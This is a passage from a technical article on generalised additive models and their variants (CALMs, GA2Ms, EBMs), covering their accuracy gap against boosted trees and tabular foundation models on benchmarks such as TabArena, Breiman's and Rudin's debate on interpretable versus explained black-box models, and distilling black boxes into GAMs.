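4. Discard the black box and fit all the curves to the real outcomes by boosting, using only the relevant cases for each curve.

The paper tests CALMs on 14 regression and 10 classification datasets. The GAM and GA2M in this table are EBMs without and with pair terms:

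| Dataset | GAM | CALM | GA2M | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (error) | 100.2 | 62.4 | 54.8 | 39.4 |
| California Housing (error) | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Airfoil noise (error) | 4.54 | 3.05 | 2.05 | 1.54 |
| Parkinson's motor score (error) | 4.11 | 2.12 | 2.57 | 1.44 |
| Power plant output (error) | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.39 | 3.09 |
| Customer churn (% correct) | 88.7 | 95.8 | 95.9 | 95.9 |

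CALMs beat the GAM on 11 of the 24 datasets and lost on none. They beat the GA2M on one dataset and lost on 11, and beat XGBoost on three and lost on 15. These counts include only differences larger than the variation between test folds. Where XGBoost was better than the GAM, CALMs closed a median of 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification. Allowing three levels of conditions raised these medians to 49% and 41%, but roughly doubled the number of interactions to read.

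CALMs do best when an effect switches between a few distinct patterns, even if the switch depends on two other features. In a synthetic example of this kind, a CALM explained 99% of the variance, while a GA2M explained 71% because no function of two features can represent an interaction among three. When an effect changes gradually, a CALM can only approximate it in steps.

In the bike model, the temperature curve changes between 6 and 7 am, so moving a case across that boundary changes the contributions of both temperature and hour. The extra jump from temperature is between 36 and 334 rentals, depending on the case, and the plot marks it with a dotted line.

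The evidence that CALMs are easier to read than GA2Ms is limited. In a study with 25 participants, people answered 54% of questions correctly using CALM curves and 34% using a GA2M's curve and heat maps. All the questions were about the hour in the bike data, and the researchers did not balance the order in which participants saw the two models. CALMs added about eight curves on average, while the GA2Ms had about 15 maps, but the number of maps was fixed at 0.9 pairs per feature, so the GA2Ms may not have needed them all.

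### Groups of features and weighted combinations

Generalised groves of neural additive models put features into separate groups. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Generalized Gloves of Neural Additive Models* (the title's spelling), give some features a straight line, some a curve, and each interacting group a small neural network of its own. Their procedure starts with straight lines for all features and moves features one at a time into a joint network until the model predicts about as well as an unrestricted network. It then tests whether features j and k interact by fitting

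g(all features except j) + h(all features except k)

A sum of two parts can't represent an interaction between two features if neither part contains both. If the sum predicts as well as a joint network that takes both features, the model can treat the two features separately.

On five-year bankruptcy forecasts for Polish companies, the procedure kept 31 of 34 features as straight lines. Modelling the ratio of operating profit to financial expenses separately from the ratio of operating expenses to liabilities lowered the AUC from 0.913 to 0.881, so the procedure grouped these two features. The final model scored 0.907 on test data, compared with 0.885 for a NAM and 0.908 for an unrestricted network. The 0.022 gap between the final model and the NAM is uncertain because only 271 of the 7,027 companies went bankrupt, and a test set with a fifth of the data would contain about 54 of them. On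 Taiwanese credit card data, the procedure used curves for only two of 23 features and formed no groups.

A group of features is readable only while it is small. If debt interacts with income and income interacts with age, the procedure puts all three in one network, and a heat map cannot show the result.

Additive index models allow interactions by bending weighted combinations of features:

prediction = g₁(weighted sum 1) + g₂(weighted sum 2) + …

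An index model adds up curves, each applied to a weighted sum of the features. Friedman and Stuetzle's projection pursuit regression has this form, and newer versions learn the weights and curves with neural networks. Two curves are enough for a product, because x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4, but neither curve shows the effect of x₁. Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022) point out in *GAM(e) Changer or Not?* that every feature can contribute to every curve, which gives up the main advantage of a GAM. An index model with one term is the same as an unknown-link model whose feature curves are all straight lines, and its weights are still easy to read.

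### Choosing between a learned link and pair terms

A learned link adds one curve to the model and affects all features, but in a single pattern. A pair term can take any pattern, but only for its own two features. The examples below assume a link that only rises and, for the pair terms, the identity link:

| Outcome | Learned link | Pair terms |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two positive features | Exact | Exact with one map |
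| Product of ten positive features | Exact, with the same link | Not exact, even with all 45 maps |
| x₁ + x₂x₃ | Impossible | Exact with one map |
| A therapy that raises risk for thin women and lowers it for heavy women | Impossible | One map |
| A three-way switch, as in the CALM example | Impossible | Approximate |

An additive model with pair terms cannot represent the product of ten features, because the product also contains interactions of three or more features. An additive model with a learned link cannot represent x₁ + x₂x₃, because this function fails the ratio test.

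It is usually better to try changing the link first. The link is a function of one variable, so it needs less data, and a wrong link can make many pairs appear to interact when one curve would account for all of them. Lengerich and colleagues demonstrate this with outcomes that mix x₁x₂ and log(x₁x₂). The purified pair term is zero when the outcome is the pure logarithm. Adding any share of the product produces the same pattern in that term, and the pattern gets stronger as the share rises.

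If FAST's highest-ranked pairs all combine the strongest features, and each pair's map follows the product of its two features' curves, the model probably needs a curved link function. The analyst should fit one and rank the pairs again. Any pairs that still rank near the top and improve predictions for held-out cases need their own terms.

Pair terms are the better first choice when experts expect one particular interaction, when an effect changes direction, or when readers need the score to stay in log-odds. If neither approach helps, the data may contain interactions among three or more features. In *Additive Gaussian Processes*, Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011) estimated how much variation came from terms of each size. For concrete strength, they attributed 71% to single features, 13% to pairs and 14% to triples, and a model with interactions of all sizes had 40% lower squared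 error than the single-feature model. Such estimates can be misleading. On diabetes data, they attributed 96% to six-way interactions, but the single-feature model made slightly fewer errors than the model with interactions of all sizes (22.4% against 23.1%).

### Signs of too many pairs

The simplest check is to add pairs in order of rank and plot the error on held-out cases. Once the error stops falling, the remaining pairs make the model harder to read without making it more accurate. The analyst can also refit the model on new samples. If the lower-ranked pairs change each time, they are probably noise or stand-ins for correlated features.

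When plotted, an unnecessary pair term often looks speckled, with isolated hot and cold cells that contain few cases. Purification can also reveal this noise in the single-feature curves. Lengerich and colleagues found that some curves became more jagged after purification because the pair terms had been hiding part of the roughness.

Too many pairs can also make a model hard to interpret, even if each one improves accuracy. In the GA2M for bike rentals, the hour appears in one curve and seven heat maps. Changing the hour from 8 am to 10 am lowers the prediction by 257 to 430 rentals for most working-day cases, depending on the other features. To find the figure for any one case, a reader would have to combine all eight plots.

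## Measuring the accuracy gap against black-box models

Every pair term makes a GAM harder to read, so before adding more, a modeller needs to know how much accuracy the model still lacks. They can find out by training a strong black-box model on the same data and comparing the accuracy of the two. A careless comparison can make the gap look much larger or smaller than it is, and most published comparisons leave out something important.

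### A fair comparison

For a table with independent rows, the comparison runs as follows:

1. Divide the rows into training and test data in several random ways, and use the same splits for every model.
2. On each split, train a linear or logistic regression, a GAM without pair terms, a GAM with pair terms and at least one strong black-box model.
3. Tune every model with similar effort, using only the training rows.
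4. Measure the errors on the test rows, in a unit that matters for the decision.
5. On each split, subtract the black-box model's error from the GAM's, and see how much the difference varies.

The splits should imitate how people will use the model. A lender who wants to score next year's applicants should train on earlier applicants and test on later ones. Small datasets need more splits because chance affects each result more. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for tabular models, uses 30 splits for datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows and nine for larger ones.

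They try each tunable model with its default settings and with 200 random alternatives. To choose among these, they divide the training rows into eight parts, train on seven, score on the eighth, and repeat until each part has been scored once. They don't use the test rows to choose settings. Otherwise, the model with the most settings to try would have the most chances to score well by luck.

The linear model shows how much there was to gain in the first place:

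share of the gap closed = (linear error − GAM error) / (linear error − black-box error)

In the comparison by Agarwal and colleagues on California Housing, the typical errors, in units of $100,000, were 0.728 for linear regression, 0.557 for the EBM, 0.532 for boosted trees and 0.492 for an unrestricted neural network. The EBM closed 87% of the gap between linear regression and the boosted trees, but only 72% of the gap between linear regression and the neural network. Its typical error was $2,500 per house larger than that of the boosted trees and $6,500 larger than that of the neural network. A modeller who compared the EBM only with boosted trees would have underestimated the accuracy gap by more than half.

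A rise in AUC from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the number of positive-negative pairs that the model ranks wrongly, while a rise from 0.70 to 0.71 reduces it by only about 3%. A hospital with 100 beds for 1,000 patients may care more about how many of the patients who later died were among the 100 with the highest predicted risks.

Step 5 matters because some splits are harder than others for every model. Suppose a GAM has errors of 50, 58, 53, 61 and 55 on five splits, and a black-box model has errors of 48, 56, 52, 58 and 53. The two ranges mostly overlap, but the black-box model has the lower error on every split, by 1 to 3 points. Because the splits share many of their rows, an ordinary standard error of the average difference will be too small, so there is still some doubt about a small advantage.

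A comparison should list GAMs with and without pair terms in separate rows and give the number of pairs. On the bike rental data, the plain GAM's error was 2.5 times that of XGBoost, while the error of the GAM with pair terms (GA2M) was 1.4 times that of XGBoost. A study that tests only one of them and calls it "the GAM" can make the accuracy gap look large or small, depending on which one it tests.

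### The dispute over a strict trade-off

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They searched extensively for good settings and used cross-validation, which took 68,500 model runs. They concluded that tabular data show no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability, and called it a misconception that only black-box models can be highly accurate. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues note in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) that two of these GAMs offered the best combinations of accuracy and interpretability: the EBM and IGANN, which builds its curves from neural networks.

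The study appeared in *Business & Information Systems Engineering* in 2026. It follows a smaller one in which Zschech and colleagues compared five GAMs with six common models on twelve datasets. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they went further and described modern GAMs as "technically equivalent" to black-box models.

Equivalence is a much stronger claim than the absence of a strict trade-off. Under a strict trade-off, every gain in interpretability would reduce accuracy, so a few datasets on which a GAM matches the best black-box model are enough to refute it. The pneumonia data are one example, as the GAM's AUC was slightly higher than that of the boosted trees. Equivalence would require the gap to be small on nearly every dataset, and Lou and colleagues' letters task is a clear exception, because the GAM made almost three times as many errors as a random forest.

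Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024) reached a seemingly opposite result. They ranked machine-learning methods by interpretability, used them to predict bicycle traffic in four cities, and found a significant negative correlation between interpretability and predictive performance.

Both results can be true. Four models, ordered from most to least interpretable, might have errors of 100, 62, 60 and 59. Accuracy rises at every step, so the correlation between the interpretability and accuracy rankings is −1. But if the first model is linear and the second is a GAM, nearly all of the improvement comes from the first step, and the GAM's error is only 5% above the best. A correlation between rankings ignores the size of the steps, so it doesn't measure the gap between a GAM and a black-box model, which is what someone choosing between them needs to know.

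Bicycle traffic is also hard to model with a plain additive model. The effect of the hour depends on whether people are going to work, as the bike rental data showed, so a good traffic model needs interactions. Other data give smaller gaps. In *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care*, for example, the GAMs' AUCs were 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points below those of the black-box models.

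### Small networks and missing black boxes

Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that compared GAMs with neural networks on 430 real datasets. The original researchers declared the neural network better on 27% of the datasets, the GAM better on 19% and the two equal on 9%. On the rest they drew no clear conclusion, often because they were interested in another model.

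For each dataset, Doohan and colleagues took the logarithm of the GAM's published error divided by the network's. A positive value means the network had the lower error, a negative value means the GAM did, and zero means a tie. For results reported as AUC, they used 1 − AUC as the error. They then examined how the log ratio varied with the year, the field, the number of rows and features, and the size of the network. Neither kind of model had a consistent advantage.

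Most of the networks were tiny, though. The papers reported network size for only 35% of the datasets, and the median was 21 parameters, not counting the input layer. Where they reported the number of hidden layers, 70% of the networks had just one. A tie with a network this small is weak evidence that a GAM can match a modern black-box model.

The review also shows that results vary a lot with who makes the comparison. Depending on the error measure, 76% to 97% of the variation that dataset characteristics left unexplained was between papers rather than between datasets in the same paper. Some of this may reflect differences in the kinds of data that fields use, and some probably reflects tuning, which most of the papers didn't describe well enough to check.

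The comparison by Billa and colleagues is much more uniform, but it contains no black-box model. They tested 16 interpretable methods, nine for regression on 137 datasets and seven for classification on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They tuned each method for up to 50 trials per fold and measured its accuracy on four test sets. The results show which interpretable model to compare with a black box, and how much more accurate it is than a linear one.

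In regression, the EBM had the best average rank and was alone in the top group. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, came next, together with IGANN and a penalised polynomial model. Linear models were among the worst. The EBM's lead over symbolic regression is less certain than the ranking suggests, because a test that used the sizes of the differences instead of the ranks found no significant difference between the two. The order stayed fairly similar when Billa and colleagues removed a quarter of the outcome's range from the training data and tested the models on that quarter.

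In classification, the EBM was slightly ahead and naive Bayes was clearly behind, but the other methods' results overlapped too much for Billa and colleagues to rank them consistently. A logistic regression may therefore be hard to beat on a given yes-or-no problem, which is another reason to include one.

Billa and colleagues also explain why their results conflict with earlier work. The researchers who introduced IGANN found that it could beat the EBM, but they had set the EBM to use no pair terms.

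### Fifty-five regression datasets without pair terms

Gerber and Lloyd (2026), in *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression*, also switched off the EBM's pair terms to save computing time, and say that this may understate its performance. Their comparison is otherwise close to the procedure above. It uses 55 regression datasets, with five test folds for each and separate cross-validation for tuning. It includes a penalised linear model (ridge regression) and two kinds of strong black box, XGBoost and TabPFN (a pretrained neural network for tables).

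The table gives the average share of variance that each model explained, adjusted slightly for the number of features. The last two columns use these averages in the formula for the share of the gap closed.

| Domain (datasets) | Ridge | EBM, no pairs | XGBoost | TabPFN | Gap to XGBoost closed | Gap to TabPFN closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and simulation (13) | 0.674 | 0.796 | 0.875 | 0.943 | 61% | 45% |
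| Behavioural and social (10) | 0.398 | 0.528 | 0.551 | 0.620 | 85% | 59% |
| Natural sciences (16) | 0.545 | 0.626 | 0.652 | 0.723 | 76% | 46% |
| Economics and pricing (16) | 0.636 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.852 | 87% | 75% |

Curves alone thus achieved most of XGBoost's improvement over a linear model, but in two of the four domains they achieved less than half of TabPFN's. The engineering data are the worst case for the EBM, perhaps because physical formulas often multiply quantities together. If so, a curved link might recover part of the loss, but Gerber and Lloyd didn't test one.

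They report that six models, including the EBM and XGBoost, are statistically tied. Among the eight models that run on an ordinary processor, XGBoost's average rank was 3.47 and the EBM's was 4.24. This gap of 0.77 is below the 1.416 that a difference must exceed to be significant in their test. But the test uses only ranks and corrects for many comparisons, so it can easily miss a real difference. XGBoost had the higher average in all four domains.

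The models were also tuned unequally, with 50 trials for XGBoost, 15 for the EBM and none for TabPFN. EBMs gain little from tuning, so the missing pair terms probably matter more.

Gerber and Lloyd's results also show why accuracy should be compared only on test data. In 43 cases, the EBM and a tree ensemble (XGBoost or a random forest) predicted the test data about equally well. In 37 of them, the tree ensemble's accuracy fell more than the EBM's between training and test data, so comparing the models on the training data would have wrongly favoured the tree ensemble.

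### Pretrained models for tables

TabPFN belongs to a new class of black-box model, the tabular foundation model. A boosted-tree model starts from nothing on every new table. A tabular foundation model has already learned, from a vast number of other tables, what relationships between columns tend to look like. *Neuralk-AI's Seldon TFM family (2026)* describes how developers build one:

1. Draw a random network of causes and effects, in which every quantity is a random function of the quantities that feed into it, plus noise.
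2. Generate a table from this network by choosing some of the quantities as features and one as the outcome.
3. Show a neural network most of the rows with their outcomes and the remaining rows without them. Adjust the network so that it gives higher probabilities to the missing outcomes.
4. Repeat with new random tables.

After this pretraining, the user gives the network a real table with known outcomes for some rows. The network reads those rows and predicts the outcomes for the others in one pass, without changing its weights. In effect, it has learned to average the predictions of many possible explanations for how the table arose, weighting each by how well it fits the known rows. It works better the more closely the real table resembles the artificial ones.

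Some developers also pretrain on real tables. Neuralk-AI points out that they must then keep those tables separate from benchmark tables, because the model could otherwise have been trained on the answers.

### Where EBMs stand on TabArena

To build TabArena, Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, 38 for classification and 13 for regression. They removed duplicates, artificial data, images in table form, tables with fewer than 500 or more than 250,000 training rows, and tables whose rows depend on one another, for instance through time. Developers can submit new models, so the ranking keeps changing.

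The main score is an Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. For each dataset, every pair of models plays a match, which the model with the lower error wins. The ratings are chosen so that a model with a lead of d points should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of its matches. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% of matches and a lead of 400 points to 91%. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

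TabArena also reports improvability, the percentage by which switching from a given model to the best one for a dataset would reduce the error, averaged over all datasets. If a model has an error of 10 on a dataset where the best model has an error of 8, its improvability there is 20%.

The EBM and linear rows below come from the full ranking in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report on a tabular foundation model of the same name. "Ensembled" entries combine the predictions of several versions of a model with different settings.

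| Model | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabAbax (foundation model) | 1,676 | 11.1% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned and ensembled | 1,410 | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| EBM, default settings | 1,192 | 22.2% |
| LightGBM, default settings | 1,184 | 21.3% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 28.0% |
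| Linear, tuned and ensembled | 988 | 33.8% |
| Linear, default settings | 861 | 38.2% |

(The improvability of Kumo-Tabular is the average of its figures for regression and classification, weighted by the number of datasets.)

With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM have equal ratings. Tuning and ensembling add 227 points to LightGBM's rating but only 63 to the EBM's. A researcher who left both at their defaults could therefore conclude that EBMs match boosted trees, while one who tuned and ensembled both could conclude that EBMs perform much worse. If only the EBM were tuned and ensembled, it would have the higher rating.

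The foundation models are far above both. In November 2026, Kumo-Tabular and its rival LimiX-2 (rated 1,948) were more than 500 points ahead of the best LightGBM entry. The formula gives Kumo-Tabular a 96% chance of beating that entry on a given dataset and a 98% chance of beating the best EBM. Many of the studies that found GAMs competitive compared them with boosted trees, random forests or small neural networks. A GAM that matches a well-tuned LightGBM no longer matches the best available model, so a claim of "no loss of accuracy" now needs to include the date and the model used for comparison.

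The field is also moving quickly. By 16 November 2026, TabArena had 109 entries, and Neuralk-AI's own foundation model, Seldon, ranked fourth. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark with 142 datasets, also tests models on tables with text columns and on predictions for later dates or new groups. TabAbax ranked tenth of the 41 methods on BeyondArena.

The EBM entries on TabArena don't correspond exactly to a single readable EBM because, even with default settings, Erickson and colleagues normally average eight copies of a model, each trained on a different seven-eighths of the training data. When the model predicts a quantity such as a price, this average is itself an EBM, and its curves are the averages of the eight copies' curves. For a yes-or-no outcome, averaging the probabilities generally doesn't produce a GAM with a logistic link, so the combined model can't be read from curves in the usual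 way. TabArena also has no separate entry for EBMs without pair terms, which would be easier to read and probably somewhat less accurate.

### Why a large Elo gap can mean a small difference in error

Elo ratings depend on how often one model beats another, regardless of the margin. If a model has a 1% lower error than another on ten datasets out of eleven, it leads by 400 points, the same lead it would have if its errors on those ten were 50% lower.

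In TabArena's regression results, the tuned and ensembled EBM is 150 points above the default random forest, with an improvability of 16.4% against 17.8%. On a single dataset, an improvability of 16.4% means an error 1/(1 − 0.164) = 1.196 times the best, and 17.8% means an error 1.217 times the best. The 150 points therefore correspond to a difference in error of about 2%.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate of the relevant gaps. It assumes that each model's improvability is the same on every dataset, which is not quite true.

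| Best EBM entry compared with | Gap in Elo, all datasets | Extra error, all datasets | Extra error, regression | Extra error, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best LightGBM entry | 156 | 4% | 7% | 3% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 703 | 20% | 19% | 21% |

TabArena measures error as 1 − AUC for most yes-or-no outcomes. If Kumo-Tabular has an AUC of 0.900 on one of these datasets, 21% more error gives the EBM an AUC of about 0.879. Whether gaining 0.02 of AUC is worth giving up readable curves depends on the decision, but that difference is easier to judge than 703 Elo points. By the same method, the EBM closes about 80% of the gap between the best linear entry and LightGBM, and a little over half of the gap between that linear entry and Kumo-Tabular.

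Improvability also has a weakness, because it measures the distance to the best model on the list. The EBM's figure therefore gets worse whenever somebody submits a new best model. Neither score can replace a test on one's own data.

### What makes the gap large

The accuracy gap comes mainly from interactions between features. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures (2026)*, GAMs lose performance on data dominated by interactions among many features, but are competitive with neural networks on tabular data in general, especially small tables.

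A modeller can measure how much of the gap comes from interactions by training XGBoost twice, once normally and once with only two-leaf trees, which make the second model additive. Both versions learn in the same way, so most of the difference between their errors comes from interactions on the scale of the score. If their errors are similar and a foundation model still beats both, pair terms are unlikely to help much. If their errors differ widely, the modeller can then test how much of the difference a curved link or a GA2M recovers.

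**Sample size** matters because a flexible model can use extra rows to learn interactions, while an additive model can't. Suppose the avoidable part of the squared error is 10 + 2,000/n for a GAM and 20,000/n for a black-box model trained from scratch, where n is the number of rows:

| Rows | GAM | Black-box model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14.0 | 40.0 |
| 1,800 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 20,000 | 10.1 | 1.0 |

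These numbers are invented, but the studies in Doohan and colleagues' review show a similar pattern for AUC. In studies from before 2017, GAMs did better than neural networks on datasets with up to 350 rows, while the networks did slightly better on datasets with at least 2,800 rows. Neither difference is significant in more recent studies.

Pretraining weakens the argument for GAMs on small tables, because a foundation model doesn't have to learn everything from a 500-row table. Erickson and colleagues found that such models do particularly well on small datasets. A small table is still a good reason to expect a GAM to match boosted trees, but not TabPFN or its successors.

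The modeller can check whether more data would widen the gap by training both models on a quarter, a half and all of the training rows. If the black-box model's lead grows at each step, it will probably keep growing as more rows are added.

**The number of features** has a less clear effect. More features allow more interactions, but they also give a flexible model more noise to fit. In Doohan and colleagues' review, neural networks tended to do better with more features, but this pattern appeared in only one of the three error measures and largely disappeared in recent studies. Billa and colleagues found that the EBM's accuracy in regression falls as the number of features grows relative to the number of rows, while linear models and symbolic regression lose less accuracy. On wide tables, it therefore makes sense to remove useless features before comparing the models.

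The gap tends to be small when one feature largely determines the outcome. Billa and colleagues found that all their methods performed similarly on regression datasets of this kind. The gap should also be small when the outcome is mostly noise, because no model can predict the noise.

### Text and images

None of these results applies to photographs, recordings or free text. Whether a dark pixel is part of a tumour or the background depends on the pixels around it. An additive model averages over all these cases, so the pixel's curve would be nearly flat. In text, "not" reverses the meaning of the words that follow, but an additive model of word counts has to give it the same contribution in "not good" and "not bad".

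Erickson and colleagues exclude image data from TabArena for a related reason: it is unclear whether tabular methods are a sensible alternative to methods designed for images. A modeller can use a neural network to turn each image into a few named measurements, such as the width of a tumour, and fit a GAM to those. The GAM's curves show exactly how the measurements affect the prediction, but the network that produced the measurements is still a black box.

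## Choosing between an additive model and an explained black box

Suppose a hospital's best black-box model predicts slightly better than its best GAM. The hospital can deploy the GAM, deploy the black box with post-hoc explanations, or train a GAM to imitate the black box. Two influential papers give conflicting advice on which kind of model to prefer.

### Breiman's case for accuracy first

In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) advised analysts to look for the most accurate model first and then try to understand why it works. He argued that a model that predicts poorly is a poor copy of the process that produced the data, and conclusions drawn from it may be wrong.

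Breiman's main example uses 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 features. Predicting that everyone survives is wrong for 20.6% of them. Logistic regression was wrong for 17.4% and a random forest for 12.3%. The two models also differed in which features mattered. Features 7 and 11 stood out in the logistic regression, but a logistic regression with only those two was wrong for 22.9%, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives. To find which features mattered in the forest, Breiman shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much the errors rose. Features 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest with either one alone was wrong for only 14.3%.

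Breiman concluded that a black box can supply more reliable information than a readable model. But the same experiment also produced a more accurate readable model, a logistic regression on feature 12 alone. Its error rate was 15.7%, lower than that of the logistic regression on all 19 features. Breiman's readable models were mainly logistic regressions and single decision trees, so we can't tell from the paper how much accuracy a GAM would have lost.

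### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use a readable model instead of explaining a black box. One reason she gives is that no explanation can match a black box completely. An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions using features the model doesn't use. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, with a linear model that included race, and claimed that the score depended on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the linear model could have matched the scores even if COMPAS never used race.

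A score is also hard to combine with other information when its workings are hidden. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it properly. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, and nobody outside the company can easily see which errors matter.

None of this would justify using a readable model that predicted much worse, so Rudin's case depends on the premise that an equally accurate readable model often exists. The argument for this premise is that many different models can predict the same dataset almost equally well. If this set of nearly best models is large and varied, a simpler function can probably approximate some of them closely, so the set probably includes a readable model.

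Breiman had used the same fact to warn against trusting any single simple model's account of the data. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect*, Rudin (2025) shares the goals of causality, simplicity and accuracy, but argues that analysts can investigate causality without relying on a single model. The warning and the premise can both be right, since a bank may find a GAM as accurate as its black box and still not know whether the curves describe its borrowers correctly.

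### Does an accurate readable model exist?

Because the argument relies on "often" and "probably", it doesn't settle the question for any particular dataset. Rudin limits the premise mainly to data with meaningful features, and admits that the readable model may be hard to find. The set of nearly best models also shrinks whenever a better black box appears. In 2018, Rudin suggested boosted trees as the standard for "best", and tabular foundation models have since raised that standard.

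Rudin proposed two rules that would force organisations to check whether they need a black box. The stricter rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would make anyone who introduces a black box report how accurate readable methods were on the same task.

*Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care* compared GAMs with black boxes at predicting deaths and length of stay. The GAMs' AUCs were at most 0.9 percentage points lower, even for GAMs that used only 2.2% of the patient features. For deaths, a gap of 0.9 points means that the black box would correctly rank nine more of every 1,000 pairs of a patient who died and one who survived.

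*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) compared models on loans from Lending Club, an online lending platform. The researchers trained the models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones, roughly as a lender would use them. With all 87 features, the EBM had an AUC of 0.674, XGBoost 0.669 and logistic regression 0.665. The researchers didn't tune the models extensively, so the EBM's small lead is weak evidence that it is better, but using it clearly did not mean losing much predictive power.

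Schwartz and colleagues recommend using a black box to choose the features for a readable model. They ranked the features by their importance in XGBoost and found that an EBM needed only about ten. The EBM's own ranking contained the same ten in a slightly different order, so using XGBoost helped little here, mainly by being faster.

They also found a pair term that seemed to make no financial sense, because it gave people with high incomes and small loans a higher risk than people with low incomes and large loans. This need not be a fault, since the separate curves for income and loan amount already lower the first group's score, and the pair term may only correct a reduction that would otherwise be too large. The model would lose little predictive power without the pair terms, as nine of them improved the F1 score, a measure of how well a model identifies defaulters, by at most 0.4%.

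Comparing models on a fixed dataset can also miss part of a readable model's value. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The larger gains came from reading the models to find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, then refitting them.

### How far post-hoc explanations can mislead

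An experiment in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) indicates how unfaithful explanations can be. Zhong, Chen and Rudin trained sets of if-then rules on three credit datasets, so they knew exactly why each model rejected an applicant. They then explained the rejections with LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a simple model to the predictions for similar cases. A faithful reason for rejection should apply only to applicants whom the model rejects, but LIME's reasons also applied to 19.8%, 15.7% and 3.3% of the applicants whom the models would approve on the three datasets. These figures appear to pool the explanations of many cases, so a single explanation would mislead less often.

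SHAP has a different limitation, which is that its contributions can predict poorly once they are averaged across cases. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, applied it to a neural network that predicts bike rentals. Adding up SHAP's contributions for each case gave a typical error of 0.37, about the same as the network's 0.38, but averaging them into one curve per feature gave an error of 1.02. A loan officer could therefore use SHAP to see how one applicant's prediction divides among the features, but could not rely on the averaged curves to predict the model's output for the next applicant.

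### Training a GAM to imitate a black box

Tan and colleagues' own proposal is to fit the curves to the black box directly. The modeller trains a black box F as usual, records its predictions for the training rows, and then fits an additive model G to those predictions instead of the real outcomes, by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ (F(xᵢ) − G(xᵢ))²

They did this for neural networks on five datasets. The table shows how well each model predicted the real outcomes, so it doesn't directly measure how closely the imitations match the networks. Lower errors and higher AUCs are better.

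| Dataset | Neural network | Imitating GAM | Imitating GAM with pair terms | Imitating decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (error) | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Loans (error) | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.13 | 2.66 |
| Telescope signals (AUC) | 0.941 | 0.908 | 0.908 | 0.914 |
| Pneumonia (AUC) | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.794 |
| FICO credit (AUC) | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.782 |

On the pneumonia and credit data, the GAM trained to imitate the network predicts as well as the network does, so a hospital or lender would have no reason to deploy the network. On the bike data, the GAM's error is more than twice the network's, so explaining the network with the GAM's curves would leave out much of what the network does.

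An imitator also copies its teacher's mistakes. Tan and colleagues generated 50,000 cases from a known formula without interactions. A large network had a typical error of 0.14, and its imitator had one of 0.12. A GAM trained directly on the outcomes had an error of 0.02. They don't report results for GAMs trained directly on the five real datasets, but Caruana and colleagues' GAM had an AUC of 0.854 on the pneumonia data, compared with the imitator's 0.822. The two studies split the patients differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, a modeller who has real outcomes should train a GAM on them before trying imitation.

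In a user study, Tan and colleagues showed one of several explanations of the bike model to 50 people with some training in machine learning or a related field. In the first stage, 24 people saw either the curves of a GAM or a four-level decision tree. Both imitated the bike model and used the same five features.

| Task | GAM curves | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the two most important features correctly | 75% | 58% |
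| Mentioned higher demand at rush hour | 42% | 0% |
| Calculated the effect of a temperature change | 33% | 25% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% |
| Average time | 11.7 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

The curves helped people see patterns but not do exact arithmetic. Among other participants, who saw only two features, everyone with a small tree calculated the change correctly, compared with 14% of those with curves. The groups had only about a dozen people each, so a third of a group is about four people. Even with the curves, most people missed the error.

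### An imitator that experts edited

Imitation makes more sense when the data contain no correct answers to learn from. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2026) studies a 370-megawatt offshore wind farm in Belgium. When a farm produces more or less than it has planned, it pays or receives a price that is only known after each 15-minute period. A controller can save money by adjusting the output every minute, but there is no dataset of the best adjustments. The researchers therefore trained a neural network by trial and error in a simulator, then trained EBMs to imitate it.

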